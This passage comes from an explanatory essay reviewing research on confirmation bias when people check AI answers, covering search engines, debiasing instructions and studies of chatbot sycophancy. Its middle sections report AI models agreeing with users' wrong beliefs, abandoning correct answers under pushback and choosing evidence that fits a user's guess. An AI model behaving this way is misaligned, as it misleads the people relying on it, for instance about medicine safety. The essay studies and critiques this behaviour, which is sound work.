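| Belief in the AI's diagnosis | 90% | 60% |

An expert should trust the AI's answer more when it agrees with her own diagnosis, because two sources now support it. The surer she is of her diagnosis, the more sceptical she should be of a different one. If she starts out 80% sure and the AI disagrees, she should keep her diagnosis, but her confidence in it should drop to 53%.

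Agreement is weaker evidence if the two sources tend to make the same mistakes. Out of 100 cases like the first one, the AI would agree with the doctor 45 times when she was right and five times when she was wrong. But if it made the same mistake as her every time they were both wrong, it would agree with her ten times when she was wrong, and agreement should make her only 82% sure. This could happen if she had learned the wrong answer from a popular website that was also in the AI's training data.

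Errors are especially hard to catch when the person and the AI are both wrong. Rosenbacke (2025), in a doctoral thesis on doctors and AI, calls these *false confirmation* errors. He distinguishes them from cases where a doctor abandons a correct diagnosis because of wrong AI advice, or keeps a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice. In an earlier experiment on ear infections, false confirmation accounted for two thirds of all errors, because almost no doctor revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI agreed with it. This can happen without bias, because a second opinion that agrees gives a doctor no reason to reconsider.

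### Did agreement have too much influence?

*What's the Difference?* by Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) describes an experiment in which 81 people each read eight short descriptions of symptoms. For each one, they chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recommendation from a simulated AI symptom checker, which the researchers scripted to agree with them in half the cases and contradict them in the other half. After hearing it, they chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence again. The researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct.

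People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Their confidence rose by 0.96 points on average after agreement, but fell by only 0.09 after contradiction. They took about 2.6 seconds to decide after agreement and 4.7 seconds after contradiction. The AI's voice, whether human-like or machine-like, made no clear difference.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI could explain the changed diagnoses. But they argue that it cannot explain the confidence ratings, because someone who simply deferred would lose about as much confidence after contradiction as they gained after agreement. The doctor who was 60% sure is a counterexample. If the AI agrees with her, she becomes 90% sure. If it contradicts her, she switches to its diagnosis and is 60% sure of that, so her stated confidence doesn't change. Someone with no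 bias could show the same uneven pattern, because the second rating is about a different diagnosis.

The people who kept their diagnosis despite the contradiction provide better evidence. Their confidence fell by only 0.36 points, much less than the average rise after agreement. The doctor who starts out 80% sure should lose far more from contradiction (27 percentage points) than she gains from agreement (16). This suggests that people gave the contradiction too little weight. But those who kept their diagnosis may have been the ones who found the AI's explanation unconvincing, and if so, they were right to discount it. The average rise after agreement also includes people who found the AI convincing.

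The faster decisions are ambiguous too. Timing began when the options reappeared and ended when the person chose, so it measures how long they took to decide, not whether they reconsidered the symptoms. People also had less to decide when they and the AI agreed.

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, measured more directly how much weight people gave to agreement. They asked 28 people who work with pathology samples, nearly all pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants estimated again with the help of an AI model that detected and counted cells. Everyone worked alone first, so the experiment does not show whether order matters.

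Among estimates that were still wrong after the AI's help, for each additional percentage point between the person's first estimate and the AI's figure, the final estimate was about 0.61 points further from the AI's figure. Rosbach and colleagues point out that this alone does not show bias. Suppose a pathologist always moves 39% of the way towards the AI's figure. If she first estimates 40%, she ends up 6.1 points away when the AI says 50% and 18.3 points away when it says 70%, even though she has treated both suggestions the same.

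People in the study gave the AI's figure more weight when it was closer to their own first estimate. When the two were within 15 points of each other, the weights were 0.60 for the AI's figure and 0.25 for their own estimate. When they were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47.

This is stronger evidence of bias, but it has two weaknesses. First, the researchers selected the two sets of estimates differently. They included close suggestions only if the AI and the person had erred in the same direction, but did not apply this condition to distant ones, which could have affected the weights. Second, a suggestion far from an expert's own estimate may deserve less weight because it is more likely to be a blunder, and the AI model did make large errors on some of the images.

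Time pressure seemed to weaken the bias, though the researchers had expected the opposite. With a ten-second countdown, participants relied more on the AI overall, but their reliance depended less on how close its figure was to their own.

### What would show that agreement biases people

To show bias, researchers have to know how much weight the AI's answer deserves. They could tell participants how often the AI is right and ask them, before and after its advice, how likely each option is to be correct, not just how confident they are in their final choice. They could then compare the changes in these estimates with the changes Bayes' rule prescribes. People who changed their estimates by about the right amount when the AI agreed with them, but too little when it disagreed, would be biased towards their own view. People who changed them too much in both cases would be relying too much on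 the AI.

Another sign would be ignoring how strong the opposing evidence is. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Kappes and colleagues in which people could change a bet on their own judgment after seeing a partner's. They took the strength of the partner's opinion into account when the partner agreed with them, but not when the partner disagreed. This is harder to defend than preferring agreement, because a confident objection should normally count for more than a hesitant one. The same experiment could be run with an AI, varying how certain its answer is.

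To learn whether agreement changes the check, researchers would also have to let people look for more evidence after seeing the AI's answer, and record which sources they open. Checking less after agreement can be sensible, since a doctor who is 90% sure has less to gain from another source than one who is 60% sure. It would be better evidence of bias if people who were equally sure of an answer chose weaker checks when it matched their first view, or stopped as soon as a page supported it but kept searching when a page did not.

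## What if the search engine or chatbot used for checking tends to agree?

Someone checking an AI answer may find mostly agreement even if they only want the truth, because the results from a search engine or chatbot depend on how the question is worded. Someone who types "caffeine health benefits" will get pages about benefits, whatever they hope to read. Chatbots also write each reply for the person asking and may give only the facts that fit that person's view.

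### Slanted queries from people who want to know

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, such as caffeine and future gas prices, and wrote the search term they would use to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated the direction of each term on a seven-point scale, which for caffeine ran from health risks to health benefits. Any term rated away from the midpoint counted as narrow.

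By this measure, 34% of the terms about coronavirus were narrow, compared with 25% for caffeine and 9% for crime rates, so most people wrote neutral queries. The terms tended to lean towards what people already believed, but the correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.24.

The correlation was stronger, at 0.34, when 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had worded their search to confirm a belief, and excluding that 8% barely changed the result. People don't always know their own motives, but they can slant a query without meaning to. Someone who suspects that coffee is bad for the heart will naturally think of the words "coffee heart risk".

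Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned such queries to measure their effect. Across six topics, 1,658 people typed one of two opposite terms into Google, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed in the direction of their search terms, by 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates and 1.39 for nuclear energy. In a follow-up on caffeine, people who saw identical results for different search terms did not differ in their beliefs, so the search results had changed people's beliefs, rather than the terms themselves.

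Another 774 people read a reply from ChatGPT 3.5 to one of these slanted queries. The replies acknowledged the opposing view, but beliefs still differed by about half a standard deviation for gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy. (The effect printed for caffeine, 0.1, is too small to fit its reported significance.) A GPT-4 version of Bing sometimes corrected the slant, for example by changing "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons", but it did so inconsistently, and the query about caffeine still affected people's beliefs.

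Assigning people slanted queries exaggerates the everyday effect, because most people's own queries are neutral. In a study of 751 people, half searched Google with their own terms and half with the broad query "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each extra point on the belief scale before the search was associated with 0.64 extra points afterwards for people who used their own terms, and 0.55 for those who used the broad query. The slant of people's own terms accounted for only about 0.045 of the 0.64, so their beliefs lasted mostly for other reasons.

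### What broader results change

Leung and Urminsky also built a search engine that secretly replaced people's queries. People named a food or drink and typed a search about its health effects, and the engine showed them Google's results for either its benefits or its risks. Those who saw benefits rated it healthier than those who saw risks (4.30 compared with 3.62). (The paper reports an effect size of 1.97, but its test statistic implies about 0.35.) The two groups found the results equally useful and relevant, so people apparently did not notice that the results were for a more slanted query than the one they had typed.

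In another study, 793 people asked a chatbot built on ChatGPT how age affects mental abilities. The researchers had told the chatbot to give half of them the most relevant answer and the rest a balanced answer with several perspectives. Those who read the balanced answers viewed ageing and mental ability about 0.4 standard deviations more positively, and again both groups found the answers equally useful.

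Getting people to correct the slant themselves was harder. A second search did not weaken the link between their earlier and later beliefs. Asking them before they searched to imagine the results of the opposite query narrowed the gap between the two groups from 1.67 points to 0.87.

These studies show that people's beliefs changed, but not whether they became more accurate, because the researchers did not score any belief as right or wrong. A balanced answer helps only when both sides are worth presenting. Leung and Urminsky point out that broader results would not help someone who wants the Eiffel Tower's opening hours, and could expose some people to more misinformation. For a patient asking about Paxlovid and verapamil, a list of pros and cons could make a known danger look like a matter of opinion.

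A tool can also influence what people read by making some topics more prominent. Schweiger, Oeberst and Cress (2014), in *Confirmation Bias in Web-Based Search*, asked 174 people to find information for an imaginary friend with depression. Participants tended to believe that psychotherapy works better than medication, although research suggested the two were about equally effective. They searched by clicking on labels, with larger labels marking topics supposedly popular with experts. When the medication labels were the largest, participants' choices of labels and articles were less one-sided. This is one of the few results based on recorded choices of what to read. However, the treatment participants finally recommended did not clearly change.

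### Searching for a false story

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments run between late 2019 and late 2021. Americans judged popular news articles whose claims could be wrong, in most cases within three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles but often disagreed with one another.

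In the first experiment, people encouraged to search online before judging an article were 5.7 percentage points more likely to call a false or misleading one true, a relative increase of 19%. In the second, people judged an article, searched, and then judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false. The effect was about as large when new participants searched for the same articles at least three months later, by which time fact-checks could have appeared.

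The fifth experiment, which used a browser extension to record the top ten Google results people saw, helps explain why. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points. Among people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one.

When people pasted a false article's headline or web address into a search engine, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of this gap came from searches that found the article itself, but with that article excluded, the figures were still 57% and 18%.

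One false article claimed that the US faced an "engineered famine" because of COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Among searches about it that included the word "famine", 63% of those with "engineered famine" returned an unreliable site, compared with none of the others. Reliable outlets rarely use such a phrase, so a search for it mainly finds sites that promote the story, a problem researchers call a *data void*.

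Copied headlines and addresses can't be the whole explanation, because they made up only 9% of searches and about a quarter of the searches that returned an unreliable site. Belief rose among people who saw unreliable sites and not among those who saw only very reliable ones, but the researchers did not assign the results at random, so the experiment doesn't prove that bad results caused the false beliefs. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste in a headline, and might have been easier to mislead whatever results they saw.

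Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth. In those experiments, it mostly made people more willing to believe whatever they were checking. In the second experiment, where people had already judged the articles, belief in true ones rose by only about 2 points, compared with 7 for false ones, so searching made people worse at telling them apart.

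*Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* found that searching online reduced belief in misinformation on average, whatever goal the researchers gave people. The reduction was largest among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and were told to confirm it. By contrast, searching misled many of Aslett and colleagues' participants, even though they were trying to judge an article fairly. The difference may be due to what people could find online about each topic.

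Pasting a chatbot's sentence into a search engine is much like pasting a headline. If the chatbot learned a false claim from a group of unreliable websites, searching for its wording may lead the checker back to them. The search is more likely to expose the error if the chatbot made the claim up, because there may be no such websites to find.

### When a chatbot chooses the evidence

Unlike a search engine, which can only select from existing pages, a chatbot can write new support for almost any view. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reviews several 2025 measurements of sycophancy. In one, models from seven families agreed with a wrong belief 64% of the time on average when the prompt included a statement such as "I believe the answer is X". In another, models changed a correct answer to a wrong one in about 15% of cases after the user disagreed.

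Chatbots tend to agree partly because developers train them on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Du (2025), in *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots*, adds that a language model produces text that fits what came before, so a question like "Why is the theory X definitely true?" makes a reply that assumes the theory is true more likely. Du doesn't test this argument.

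Batista and Griffiths asked what would happen to a perfectly rational person who didn't know a chatbot was choosing evidence to suit them. Suppose the hidden rule is "even numbers", and 100 users have seen the triple 2, 4, 6. They consider only two rules, "even numbers" and "even numbers going up by two", and think each is 50% likely. Each user tells the chatbot which rule they suspect and gets one new triple. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose one in five triples of even numbers goes up by two.

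One kind of chatbot ignores the user's guess and picks any triple that fits the true rule. Of 100 users, 80 will see a triple such as 8, 20, 4, which refutes "up by two". The other 20 will see one that fits their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. By Bayes' theorem, they become 83% sure of the wrong rule, because it always produces such triples and the right one rarely does.

A sycophantic chatbot picks a triple that fits the user's guess. Of 100 users, 50 guess "up by two", see a triple that goes up by two, and become 83% sure they are right. The other 50 guess "even numbers". Forty of them see a triple that refutes "up by two", while ten happen to see one that goes up by two and become 83% sure of the wrong rule.

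| After one triple | Chatbot that follows the true rule | Chatbot that follows the user's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Users certain of the right rule | 80 | 40 |
| Users 83% sure of the wrong rule | 20 | 60 |
| Average belief in the wrong rule | 17% | 50% |

With the sycophantic chatbot, the average belief in the wrong rule is still 50%, but every user is now more confident in one rule or the other. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average stays the same for any set of rules, as long as each user's chance of stating a rule equals their degree of belief in it. More rounds don't help the group either. A user who keeps guessing "up by two" will be 96% sure of that rule after the second triple and 99% sure after the third.

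These users have no confirmation bias. Their only mistake is treating the triples as independent of what they told the chatbot. If they knew how the chatbot chose the triples, they would give them a likelihood ratio of 1 and their beliefs would not change.

This is worse than an ordinary weak check, which should at least make people less sure of wrong answers on average. Slanted search results could similarly mislead people who mistake them for a fair sample. That may be another reason the participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment grew surer of GPT-4's wrong answers.

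### Testing the argument with GPT-5.1

Batista and Griffiths then had 557 people play a version of Wason's number game with a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. The hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even. People saw 2, 4, 6, typed a guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The chatbot showed them another triple that fitted the rule, and they guessed and rated again. After three rounds, they had seen only two new triples. The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups.

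| How the chatbot chose triples | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number triples | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To break the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on choosing triples (default GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Another chatbot, which had instructions to praise people's thinking, led 11.8% to the rule.

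By default, GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as the chatbot instructed to fit people's guesses. People became slightly more confident, although about 94% of them were wrong. The triples were all supposed to fit the rule, so checking each one separately would not have revealed the problem, which was the choice of true examples the chatbot left out.

The random triples may have worked better than those chosen to disprove a guess because they could rule out more ideas at once. A triple such as 2, 8, 14 disproves "up by two", but people could still wrongly guess that the numbers must go up in equal steps. With random triples, though, people's confidence fell sharply, and seven in ten still didn't find the rule.

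The chatbot chose every triple, so the experiment shows how people respond to one-sided evidence but not whether they would seek it out. The game also makes the result more likely, because a typical guess is narrower than the rule, as in Wason's version.

The results on confidence are much firmer than those on discovery. The difference in discovery between triples that fitted people's guesses and triples that broke them could easily be due to chance. Discovery was lower with default GPT-5.1 than with the chatbot that broke people's guesses, but the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers tested for it in one direction. The clearest difference in discovery, between default GPT-5.1 and random triples, comes from a comparison the researchers had not planned as a main test.

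About 16% of people who saw random triples dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with under 2% of those whose triples fitted their guess. This difference could have distorted the averages, but it can hardly explain a gap of more than 60 points.

### When a language model does the checking

Asking a chatbot to check its own answer or another chatbot's leaves the choice of tests to a language model. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how models choose tests in a game like Wason's. Each model played 80 games of up to 45 turns. At the start of a game, it was given a triple that fitted a hidden rule. On each turn, it guessed the rule and proposed a new triple, then was told whether that triple fitted.

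Jhaveri and colleagues calculated a ratio like Wason's by dividing the number of triples that broke a model's current guess by the number that fitted it. Without extra help, the ratio ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so every model proposed more triples that fitted its guess than broke it. The models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games. The researchers count eleven models, but three of them appear twice, with and without a "thinking" mode that writes out its reasoning first.

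Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often, but the ratio did not fully explain their success. In thinking mode, Qwen3-32B's success rose from 33% to 41%, while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that a test can fit the guess and still refute it, but say this is less likely because their hidden rules are generally broad.

They also tried two instructions that had helped people in similar games. For *Think-in-Opposites*, they told the model to pick a property of its last triple and propose one with the opposite property, such as a decreasing triple after an increasing one. For *Dual-Goal*, they told it to find two rules, one for triples that fit and one for those that don't.

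| Average success | No extra instruction | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six runs in thinking mode | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five runs without it | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The average rise from 42% to 56% in the paper's summary applies only to the thinking mode. Without that mode, Dual-Goal made most of the models less successful.

Training could partly replace the instruction. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on tests that the same models had proposed under Think-in-Opposites. The models then found more rules without being told to think that way. The smallest model also got better at correcting its mistakes in mathematics. When it could retry up to five times after a wrong answer, it solved 60% of one set of competition problems, up from 33%. But the researchers told it each time that its answer was wrong, whereas someone checking an AI's answer doesn't know whether it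 is wrong.

In these experiments, models tested their own guesses, and they might test another model's answer differently. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may choose better tests. The material a model works from can mislead it even if it tests well. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) isolates this problem by showing a model the same false answer twice, once with clearly worded output from a software tool and once with misleadingly worded output. If the model's verdict changes, the wording must be the cause.

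### Leading and neutral questions

People who ask a chatbot to check something often suggest the answer they expect. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real conversations about health, found that people often asked leading questions about treatments. Some of the treatments were inappropriate, so a reply that agreed could reinforce a mistake.

A chatbot is more likely to agree when the user sounds committed to a view. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites earlier work by Dubois and colleagues, who found that sycophancy increased when users stated a view instead of asking a question, and increased again when they expressed conviction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) cites research in which claims of authority also made models more sycophantic. A patient who writes "My doctor is certain these are safe together" may therefore get a less independent check than one who asks whether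 they are.

Models don't always lean towards yes, though. Another study cited in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* rephrased questions to ask whether the model agreed, and found that it tended to answer no. Most tests of sycophancy measure only how much a model gives in to the user, so they would not detect one that has become too contrary.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that earlier messages in a conversation, and what a chatbot remembers about the user, can also make it more agreeable. Asking again in different words may still help. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), models that had accepted a false claim gave the right answer to a freshly worded question in 101 of 115 cases.

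Some users have reached similar conclusions on their own. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes one who avoids asking whether bananas are an allergen and asks about their benefits and drawbacks instead. That removes the hint, but a neutral question still has to ask about the point in doubt. This one is so vague that the reply might not mention allergies.

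For the newsletter post *Confirmation bias in search*, Stafford asked Google opposite questions. "Is Sheffield an unsafe city?" returned a claim that it was the most dangerous major city in South Yorkshire, while "Is Sheffield a safe city?" returned a claim that it was among the safest in the UK. But when other people tried the same thing, the two questions did not return different answers. Stafford admits he stopped after one example that confirmed what he expected.

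### One claim, three questions

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that Paxlovid and verapamil are safe together, and she wants to check with a second chatbot. She could ask a leading question, "Paxlovid and verapamil are safe together, right?", or one that leads the other way, "Paxlovid and verapamil are dangerous together, aren't they?" She could also ask a neutral question, "Is there an interaction between Paxlovid and verapamil, or not?"

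In this invented example, the first chatbot says 400 pairs of medicines are safe to take together and is right about 300 of them. The second chatbot tends to give the answer suggested by the question's wording.

| Question to the second chatbot | Right answers it supports | Wrong answers it supports | Belief after support | Belief after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe together, right?" | 294 of 300 | 60 of 100 | 83% | 13% |
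| Neutral | 270 of 300 | 25 of 100 | 92% | 29% |
| "Dangerous together, aren't they?" | 180 of 300 | 5 of 100 | 97% | 56% |

If she asks "Safe together, right?" and the chatbot agrees, her belief should rise only from 75% to 83%. That question exposes 40 of the 100 wrong answers, compared with 75 for the neutral question. But if the chatbot objects, that is stronger evidence of a wrong answer than an objection to the neutral question, because the wording encouraged it to agree.

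Asking whether the medicines are dangerous exposes 95 wrong answers but also leads the chatbot to object to 120 right ones. If the chatbot still says the pair is safe, she has the strongest evidence of safety in the table. She can also ask both leading questions in separate conversations. If the chatbot agrees both times, its replies depend on her wording, and she should check another source.

Her wording matters less when she consults a source whose contents are fixed. Searches for "Paxlovid verapamil safe" and "Paxlovid verapamil danger" may bring up different pages, but Pfizer's table of interactions will be the same whichever search she uses to find it.

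## Does telling people to look for errors help?

Telling people to look for errors usually changes what they test, but it doesn't always help them find the truth. The instruction seems to help most when it also suggests where an error would show up. But most of the evidence comes from puzzles, prices and history questions. A well-known experiment on making people think harder about AI advice did not ask them to look for evidence against the advice.

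### Telling people to break their own guess

Wason thought his students were able to refute their guesses but not ready to try. If he was right, asking them to try should be enough. In 1980, Ryan Tweney and colleagues asked people to do so on the 2, 4, 6 problem. *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (Branchini, Burro and Bianchi, 2023) quotes the instructions, which give the example of someone who thinks the rule is three equal numbers. That person should test a triple they don't expect to fit, such as 5, 7, 9. If the experimenter says it fits, the guess is wrong.

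People readily followed this advice, but they were no more efficient at finding the rule. Introducing the idea of refutation only after they had become convinced of a guess didn't help either. Teaching them to consider several hypotheses at every step made them worse at finding it.

One problem is that someone who knows only to try triples that don't fit their guess can't tell which ones to choose. Neither 6, 4, 2 nor 1, 7, 23 fits the guess "even numbers going up by two", but only 1, 7, 23 gets a "yes", which shows that the guess is wrong.

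Later experiments had more success. Gorman and Gorman (1984), in *A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task*, asked some people to disconfirm their guesses and others to confirm them, and gave a third group no strategy. Those who tried to disconfirm got more refuting results and solved the problem more often. Gorman, Gorman and colleagues (1984), in *How disconfirmatory, confirmatory and combined strategies affect group problem solving*, reported similar benefits for groups working on another task and for individuals working on Wason's.

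Gorman and Gorman thought their instruction worked because participants did not find out whether their guesses were right until the experiment ended. In most earlier versions, people who announced a wrong guess were told so immediately, so they had less need for a good test. People checking an AI answer don't usually get immediate feedback either, which is a reason to expect the instruction to help them.

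The benefit disappeared when the rule was harder to find. Gorman, Stafford and Gorman (1987), in *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses*, used the rule "three different numbers". Rising, falling and irregular triples all fit this rule, and only a repeated number gets a "no". About 3% of triples made from the numbers 1 to 100 repeat a number, so people are unlikely to propose one by chance. People told to disconfirm proposed more triples that clashed with their guesses, but they didn't get the refuting results they needed and were not significantly more successful.

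A critical partner may help people find errors. *Factors That Affect Confirmation Bias and Success in a Hypothesis Testing Task* (1989), a doctoral dissertation, reports experiments in which people tried to work out the rule behind a sequence of playing cards. In the first experiment, people told to disconfirm their guesses played fewer confirming cards but did not find significantly more rules. They did find more if they also had to think of several hypotheses, or if they had a partner whose job was to prove them wrong. In the second experiment, the instruction alone worked about as well as the partner. A later analysis suggested that partners helped by playing more informative cards, and perhaps by making people less sure of themselves.

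### Giving people something to find

In their most successful experiment, Tweney and colleagues asked people to find two rules, called Dax and Med, and did not ask them to refute anything. Dax was the usual rule, any three increasing numbers, and Med covered all other triples. The experimenter called each triple a Dax or a Med instead of saying "yes" or "no".

*Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 task* (Ball and Gale, 2006) reports that about 20% of people solve the standard problem, while over 60% solve the dual-goal version. The dual-goal version also helped with the harder rule, "three different numbers". When Gorman and colleagues made this the Dax rule, 88% of participants found it, compared with 21% of those looking for a single rule.

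The invented names don't seem to matter, because Ball and Gale got the same benefit when they called the two kinds of triple "fits" and "does not fit". Their analysis suggested that the two-rule version worked by leading people to try at least one decreasing triple. But they did not assign people to try one, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

Gorman and colleagues noticed that participants discovered the limits of the Dax rule by looking for examples of Med. Participants could keep their habit of making positive tests, since a negative test of one rule was a positive test of the other. The same change of wording is possible when checking an AI answer. A patient who wants to "refute" the claim that two medicines are safe together may not know what to type, but she would know what to look for if she set out to find an interaction.

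In *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025) gave people a more general method. They divided 180 people into three equal groups, and everyone worked on the standard problem with up to three chances to announce the rule. One group first practised thinking in opposites with shapes. If all the shapes in an example had straight sides, participants were to ask whether that mattered and test it by proposing shapes with curved sides. They then did the same with numbers, writing down a property of 2, 4, 6 and its opposite before choosing a triple. A second group only listed properties and proposed triples that had them. The third group had no training.

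Of those who thought in opposites, 78% found the rule, compared with 38% of those who listed properties and 37% of those without training. The first group also switched between properties more often and tried a decreasing triple sooner and more often. They tested fewer triples before each announcement than the untrained group, so they didn't succeed through persistence. But those who succeeded took longer than successful people without training, because writing down properties and opposites takes time.

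Decreasing triples probably helped by showing people which properties mattered. Someone who gets a "no" for 6, 4, 2 learns that the order of the numbers matters, and a "yes" for 3, 5, 7 shows that they needn't be even. Decreasing triples can't refute a guess like "even numbers going up by two", so the experiment is better evidence for changing one feature at a time than for trying to refute a guess.

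The method also suits this puzzle unusually well because "increasing" has an obvious opposite. The word "safe" has one too, but a date such as 14 March does not. Branchini and colleagues say their results can't yet support conclusions about hypothesis testing in general.

The table shows what the instructions changed in these experiments.

| Instruction | Did people choose different tests? | Did more people find the rule? |
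|---|---|---|
| Break your guess (Tweney and colleagues, 1980) | Yes | No |
| Break your guess, with no feedback on guesses until the end (Gorman and Gorman, 1984) | Yes | Yes |
| Break your guess, with a harder rule (Gorman and colleagues, 1987) | Yes | No |
| Break your guess, in a card game (1989 dissertation) | Yes | In one of two experiments |
| Find two rules (Ball and Gale, 2006) | Yes | Yes |
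| Think in opposites (Branchini and colleagues, 2025) | Yes | Yes |

All these people were testing their own guesses, whereas a person checking an AI answer is testing someone else's. An instruction to look for errors might help less in that case, because people may already try to refute ideas that aren't their own. Farris and Revlin (1989), in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, found that students consistently tried to disconfirm a hypothesis when they only had to assess it, but used a different strategy when they also had to come up with it themselves. Yet in Cowley and Byrne's experiments, most of the triples people chose to test Peter's guess were not serious attempts to refute it, so people don't always test someone else's idea hard without being asked.

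### Thinking of reasons against a judgment

People can also misinterpret evidence, even if they didn't choose it. *Consider the opposite* is an instruction to think of reasons one's judgment could be wrong. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a version of it on people reading studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. In an earlier experiment, supporters and opponents had both become more convinced of their views after reading evidence for and against deterrence.

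The blog post *How to overcome bias* (Mind Hacks, 2017) describes two instructions that Lord and colleagues compared. The first told people to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror. The second told them to ask at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. The second reduced the bias more. Lord and colleagues got a similar result in an experiment on how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

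A likely reason is that people who interpret evidence unfairly often believe they are already being fair, so a reminder to be fair gives them nothing new to do. Asking how they would have judged the opposite result gives them a specific check to make. For example, a patient who ignores a warning about her medicines because the web page is five years old could ask whether she would also have ignored a five-year-old page that called them safe.

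Mussweiler and colleagues tried the approach on anchoring. Warning people about anchoring hadn't reduced it, even when researchers told them which way it would push their estimates. Offering a prize for the best estimate hadn't worked either. Strack and Mussweiler argued that one-sided facts cause anchoring. If they're right, giving reasons against the anchor should work better.

In their first study, an experimenter took a dented ten-year-old Opel to 60 mechanics and car dealers and asked whether it was worth repairing. He told some that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 German marks, and others about 5,000. An independent expert had valued it at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one, so one suggestion was a little too low and the other a little too high. Half of the participants had to give reasons against the suggested price before making their own estimate,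 and this reduced how much the suggestion influenced them. The participants were experienced and had the car in front of them, so they weren't short of information.

Politeness might also explain this result. A mechanic may not want to tell a possible customer that his car is worth much less than he thinks, and asking for reasons against the price gives the mechanic permission to say so. To test this, Mussweiler and colleagues looked at whether people who gave more reasons were less influenced by the price, because the effect of permission alone would not depend on the number of reasons.

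The experimenter also asked about one particular price. Listing reasons why this Opel isn't worth 5,000 marks doesn't teach a mechanic to question the next figure he hears. In a second study, the effects of the suggested number and of the reasons against it simply added together. If that is generally true, thinking of reasons against a correct figure would pull people away from it too.

Leung and Urminsky's experiment on slanted searches is closer to checking an answer. Asking people to imagine the results of the opposite query roughly halved the difference between two groups' beliefs. As in the car study, though, the researchers measured people's judgments and not whether they chose better evidence.

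### Why asking for ten objections can backfire

Thinking of ten reasons against an answer can help less than thinking of a few. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found this for *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think an event was likely all along once one knows it happened. Students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some then read that the British had won, and others that the Gurkhas had.

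In the second of two experiments, 79 students estimated how likely the result would have seemed if they hadn't known it. Some of them first listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won. A control group estimated one side's chances without knowing who had won.

| Group | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Did not know who won | 48% |
| Knew who won, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew who won, asked for two ways the other side could have won | 54% |
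| Knew who won, asked for ten | 68% |

Students who had to think of ten ways the other side could have won ended up surer that the actual result had been likely than students who hadn't thought of any. They came up with nearly nine on average, far more than the group asked for two, but they typically rated the task's difficulty at 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for that group. Sanna and colleagues think the students took the difficulty as a sign that the other side had few ways to win.

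An earlier experiment by Schwarz and colleagues supports this explanation. People who had to recall 12 occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six. The result reversed when people could blame their difficulty on music playing in the background.

The evidence that ten reasons do harm is stronger than the evidence that two help. The differences between 54% and 58% and between 54% and 48% could both easily be due to chance. The students also couldn't look anything up.

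People can sometimes learn from how hard it is to find objections. A pharmacist who struggles to find any objection to combining two medicines has some reason to think the combination is safe, but a patient who struggles has mostly learned that she knows little about medicines. She would do better to think of one or two places where a problem would show, and look there, than to try to come up with ten objections.

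### Making people think before they follow AI advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether people rely less on wrong AI advice when *cognitive forcing functions* interrupt a quick decision and make them think about it. In an online experiment, 199 people looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time.

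In two of the designs, people saw the advice and an explanation straight away, in one of them with a note when the AI was unsure. Three other designs forced them to think:

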